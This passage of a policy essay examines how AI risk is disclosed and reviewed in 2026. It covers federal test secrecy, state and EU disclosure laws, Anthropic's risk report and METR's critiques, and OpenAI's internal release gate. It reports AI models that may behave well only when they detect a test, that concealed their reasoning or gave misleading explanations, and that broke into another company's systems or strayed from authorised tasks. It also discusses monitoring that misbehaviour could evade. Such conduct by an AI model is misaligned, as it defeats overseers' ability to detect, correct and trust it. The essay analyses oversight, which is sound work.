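There is also a good case for classifying the NSA's test. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American experts consider possible. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who criticised the secrecy in the Daily Signal, accepted there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none to "hide how the program works". Protect Democracy did not ask for the test or the threshold. The dispute is therefore more about secrecy over the procedure than over hacking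 methods.

Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. Customer lists are valuable to competitors, and a list of organisations with access to a powerful hacking tool would help anyone trying to steal the tool. Yet Anthropic published the names of eleven Glasswing partners in April, so naming them can't always be dangerous. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners is much easier to justify. Stating that hospitals or electricity companies qualify would not identify any customer, and a company that was turned down would at least know why.

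The security argument is weak for the rest of the framework. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing who makes the decision, how long it may take, and whether the developer gets written reasons and can appeal. The seven pages may also describe how the government protects a model during testing. The government could black those parts out, but it claims that it cannot separate them from the rest and release any part of the document. The judge can check this claim by reading the document in private, which the Freedom of Information Act allows. The government could also name the law it relies on without publishing its lawyers' advice.

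In September 2026, Protect Democracy complained that the largest AI companies had seen rules that Congress had not. This put lawmakers in the same position as Michigan's governor in the Fermi case. The companies may have promised confidentiality, but members of Congress also routinely receive secret information.

After Fable 5 returned, the government could have published a short notice describing the type of problem, how serious the government thought it was and what change the government had accepted. Anthropic published its own account of all three on 30 June, so a notice at the same level of detail would have given attackers nothing new. It would have shown whether the government agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor.

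## AI risk reports and the outsiders who review them

The federal reviews of AI models in 2026 were officially voluntary, and the government did not publish the results. Laws do require the largest developers to disclose some safety information. Developers do this mostly in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and in risk reports, which give the developer's argument for how large the remaining danger is. A risk report resembles the safety case that a British reactor company gives its regulator, except that an AI developer usually has no regulator to satisfy.

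### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Three American states have passed their own laws.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | To whom | When | Can an outsider dispute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A model report covering risks, tests and safeguards | The EU's AI Office | Normally before release | No formal procedure |
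| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework and a report on each new model; serious incidents; summaries of the risks from internal use | The public gets the framework and model reports, and a state emergency office gets the rest | Model report by the day of release; incidents within 15 days; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No formal procedure |
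| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework; serious incidents | The public gets the framework, and the state gets the incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | No formal procedure |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar documents, plus an independent audit from 2028 | The public, the state and the auditor | Audit every year, whether or not the developer releases anything | The auditor can criticise the developer, but others have no formal procedure |

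The European rules come closest to a licence, because the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. The American laws mostly punish developers that fail to publish or report. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. So a developer that honestly calls a risk low and turns out to be wrong has probably not broken the law.

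The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audit as the first that any state has required of large AI developers. Until it begins, a developer can largely choose whether an outsider examines its claims and who that outsider is.

### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. These models included Claude Mythos 5, which trusted partners had been using since June, and the more capable Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. The company has no plans to release it.

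The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as "low". It had rated the risk "very low" in February, but raised the rating after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

The argument consists of eight claims. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do serious harm unnoticed. It then expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It divides misalignment it may have missed into the "pervasive" kind, which affects a model's behaviour generally, and the "context-dependent" kind, which appears only in some circumstances. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely and expects little harm from context-dependent misalignment.

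Anthropic next argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment were known or context-dependent. It is less confident about pervasive misalignment, where it calls prevention "somewhat likely". Its remaining claims are that it has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building a misaligned model.

Anthropic bases its judgement that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker ones. It thinks that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the behaviour of the models covered by the report each make such misalignment unlikely. It also thinks that experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, and the particular way it trained the models in the report, each make such misalignment somewhat unlikely.

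Four modest reasons can together support a strong conclusion if they are largely independent, but these four may share a weakness, because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being secretly misaligned, and that testing catches four in five misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 5%. If the model usually recognises the tests, and they would therefore catch only one in five, a clean result lowers it only to about 17%. Readers of a risk report therefore need to know how reliably the tests catch misaligned models, as well as whether the model passed.

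Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and gave this review its own section. The review may have caught mistakes, but it cannot reassure anyone who doubts that Claude is trustworthy.

### METR's review

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and investigates incidents involving them. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

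On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could read passages that the public could not, but did not have the wider access that Anthropic has since promised to evaluators.

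The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards took a similar position in its 1956 letter on the Fermi reactor. In both cases the experts could accept the present situation and still reject the applicant's argument for it.

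Jurkovic and colleagues also agreed with Anthropic because the model lacked certain abilities, an argument that will no longer hold once a later model has them. Anthropic concedes in its report that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Without that argument, the company would have to rely on its alignment training and monitoring, which METR found less convincing.

The passages missing from the public version affected METR's opinion of the monitoring, and included examples that made it look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But even a careful reader of the public version would have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, the Department of Energy had to publish relevant information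 that did not support its case.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the changes METR made in response to the company's comments were minor and didn't alter METR's conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto matters most when a review is much worse for the company than this one was.

METR could not have stopped a release even if it had rejected Anthropic's conclusion. Mythos 5 had been in use since June, Model 2 was already in use inside the company, and the review came out fourteen weeks after the period the report covered. METR's opinion also has no formal force. In thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that under Anthropic's safety policy, the people who can block a big advance in capability are its chief executive, its chief science officer, its board and its Long-Term Benefit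 Trust, which is supposed to represent the public interest. The policy says only that Anthropic will "work towards" getting comprehensive outside reviews. The trust could have requested such a review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### The dispute over the speed of research

METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly about automated research and development, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold of progress twice as fast as before AI sped up the work. In August it said it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident of this than before.

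METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Four of its researchers had spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

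Outsiders can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

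That is a good reason to hide the techniques behind the speed-up, but a weaker reason to hide its size, because a rival cannot copy a growth rate. According to Scripps News, the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. However, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which readers of a drug company's press release often did not.

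Anthropic also controls the thresholds, and it changed the one for automated research between its February and August reports, possibly for sound technical reasons. A reactor company, by contrast, can't change the cooling criteria while the regulator is deciding whether its plant meets them.

An earlier METR review shows what a reviewer without formal power can achieve. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was small, that the framing might affect the answers, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

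METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR then published both its original review and an updated one, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The objection seems to have improved the written argument, but Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

### How much time reviewers have had

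METR published all its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports after the company had released the models they covered.

| METR's review | Newest released model covered | Approximate time since its release |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 weeks |
| Sabotage risk, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 month |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 weeks |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 19 weeks |
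| Automated research, November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 21 weeks |

These are publication dates, and METR started work earlier. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. For the March review, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. These exchanges take time, so faster reviews might be shallower.

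Evaluators have sometimes had very little time to test a model before release. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days for some safety tests, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers had discovered some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. The federal framework completed in August 2026 allows up to 30 days.

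Longer access may become more common. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access to its premises and researchers much like an employee has, so they could study a model while the company is still building it. But Mother Jones points out that such access depends on company policy, and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. Before publishing harsh findings, an evaluator has to consider that the company could end its access.

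### OpenAI's internal gate

OpenAI's own staff have stopped a release, which METR has no power to do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models. The company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI may not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release.

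OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the changes would add about 20% to the computing needed for development.

The following month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* wrote that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

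OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, describes stricter rules. The company now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. If OpenAI applies the rules properly, an unresolved question can keep a model from employees as well as customers.

This is prior resolution with the applicant acting as its own regulator. The Astra decision shows that it can work, since OpenAI gave up a planned product launch over a safety problem. But outsiders know little about how badly the model did, what score would have been good enough, or how OpenAI dealt with the problem in the next version. They would also have heard nothing about a model that narrowly passed when it should have failed. The research groups METR and Redwood Research separately found gaps in how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally.

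### Who may speak to an evaluator

An external evaluator depends on a company's employees as well as its documents, because employees know which questions to ask. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

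All three disputed OpenAI's account and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still pass on something that the company had not authorised. A company could also strictly enforce a confidentiality rule because it disliked what the evaluator was hearing. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell which happened. But other employees may become more cautious in either case, and an evaluator would struggle to notice what they no longer mentioned.

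SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with authority to act on it, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list. Alternatively, the developer and the evaluator could agree in writing, before a review starts, on what staff may discuss. Companies would still want to protect trade secrets, but employees would know the limits.

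The same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned and criticised the company publicly. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He thought rules would not be enough without a stronger safety culture. AI companies' employees have had no forum comparable to the emergency cooling hearings, where the AEC's doubters could answer questions about safety under oath in public, though two of them lost their posts.

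### Duties that start with a release

Many disclosure rules take effect when a company releases a model. This timing is convenient because companies already run tests and write a system card then, but some AI safety researchers think it is the wrong moment.

Their first complaint is that if a safety document holds up a model's launch, managers will press their staff to finish it quickly, because companies are usually in a hurry to release. The document may then be poor, and safety researchers will have spent time on paperwork that they could have done better a month later.

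They also argue that much of the danger comes before a model is released, or even if it never is. A model used inside the company might sabotage the company's research, or someone might steal the model. Rules about releases can also mislead people into thinking a model is harmless until customers have it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Axios had reported warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI about unreleased models, some of which had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations in tests.

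A rule that applied only to releases would never have required Anthropic to say anything about Model 2, even though the company's staff were using it every day. A report on one new model might also miss faults in how a company operates. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that it had run contractors' conversations for eleven months without the filters meant to stop its models helping anyone make a biological weapon.

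The critics therefore prefer regular reports that cover everything a company is using. METR took a similar approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing the AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month without waiting for a model release. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said that, for misalignment, periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public launch.

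But a periodic report may arrive too late. If a company starts using a model the day after one report, the next could be months away. Until then, outsiders have to judge the new model by evidence about the old one, which is reasonable only if models improve slowly and the safeguards have some margin. METR's findings weaken both assumptions. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and if its rate of progress has doubled, six months now brings as much change as a year did before.

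Release is also when an outside body has the most influence, because the body can delay something the company wants. Astra shows that even an internal reviewer can use this influence. If safety reports only describe models already in use, the reviewer has to persuade a company to give up a tool it depends on, and Justice Douglas's warning about momentum applies again.

Requiring an assessment before companies use a model internally would address the timing problem, but it would make the work more rushed and might encourage companies to keep their best models secret for longer. It seems more sensible for companies to report regularly on all their models and do a shorter check before giving staff or customers a much more capable one. California's law already partly does this by requiring both model reports and summaries of internal risks, but the public does not automatically see the summaries.

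Companies' commitments on internal use vary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with the Californian and European rules, applies to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. A fast-moving company does need some flexibility, but without binding provisions, outsiders have little basis for saying it has broken a commitment.

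### Opening a safety case to opponents

The nuclear cases suggest letting outsiders challenge these arguments in front of someone who can reject them. The mildest version is to publish enough evidence for readers to form their own opinion. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, makes this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that publication would let AI companies learn safety methods from one another, let independent scientists join the debate, and let everyone judge whether the evaluators were any good. An evaluator that was too friendly to a company would be easier to spot.

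Cotra's first benefit and McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap mostly concern different information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Companies become safer when they learn how rivals detect misbehaving agents, but may become more dangerous when they learn how rivals train models faster. The hard cases are techniques that have both effects. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out, and notes that METR itself did not publish the prompts it used to investigate an incident at OpenAI.

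If Anthropic had invited public comments on its August report for 30 days, readers could have questioned whether its four reasons for trusting the models were independent, or why it had changed its threshold. They could not have found what METR found in the withheld examples, because they would not have known that the monitoring looked worse there. Public comment is easy to arrange and worth having, but it mainly tests a report's reasoning, not the evidence withheld from readers.

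*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, makes a more demanding proposal. It suggests that reviewers should also consider a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. This would help counter reviewers' tendency to look for reasons to agree with the developer's argument when it is the only one they read.

An opponent who had read the internal version of the August report could have objected that Anthropic's monitoring would miss the kind of misbehaviour in the withheld examples. Anthropic would have had to answer with test results, and a panel could have decided whether the answer was good enough. Opposing lawyers in ordinary court cases often read confidential documents on condition that they keep them secret, so secrecy alone doesn't rule out such a challenge. METR did part of the opponent's job, but there was no panel, and Anthropic had no duty to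 reply.

Cotra doubts that the field is ready for formal verification. It has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. A panel asked to rule on whether a risk is "low" would mostly choose between experts' intuitions. But the science of emergency cooling was also immature in 1972, and the hearing was useful largely because it exposed how many of the government's own specialists had doubts. A panel could do the same for AI without ruling on the overall risk, provided it could question a company's staff and protect them afterwards.

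Time is a more serious difficulty. The cooling hearing took more than 120 days, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5 only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. A trial for every model would either stop releases or finish too late to affect them. Instead, opponents could challenge the methods a company uses for all its models, such as its monitoring, once or twice a year. The company would keep releasing models in the meantime, as the AEC kept licensing reactors, unless the panel had the power to stop releases when an objection looked serious.
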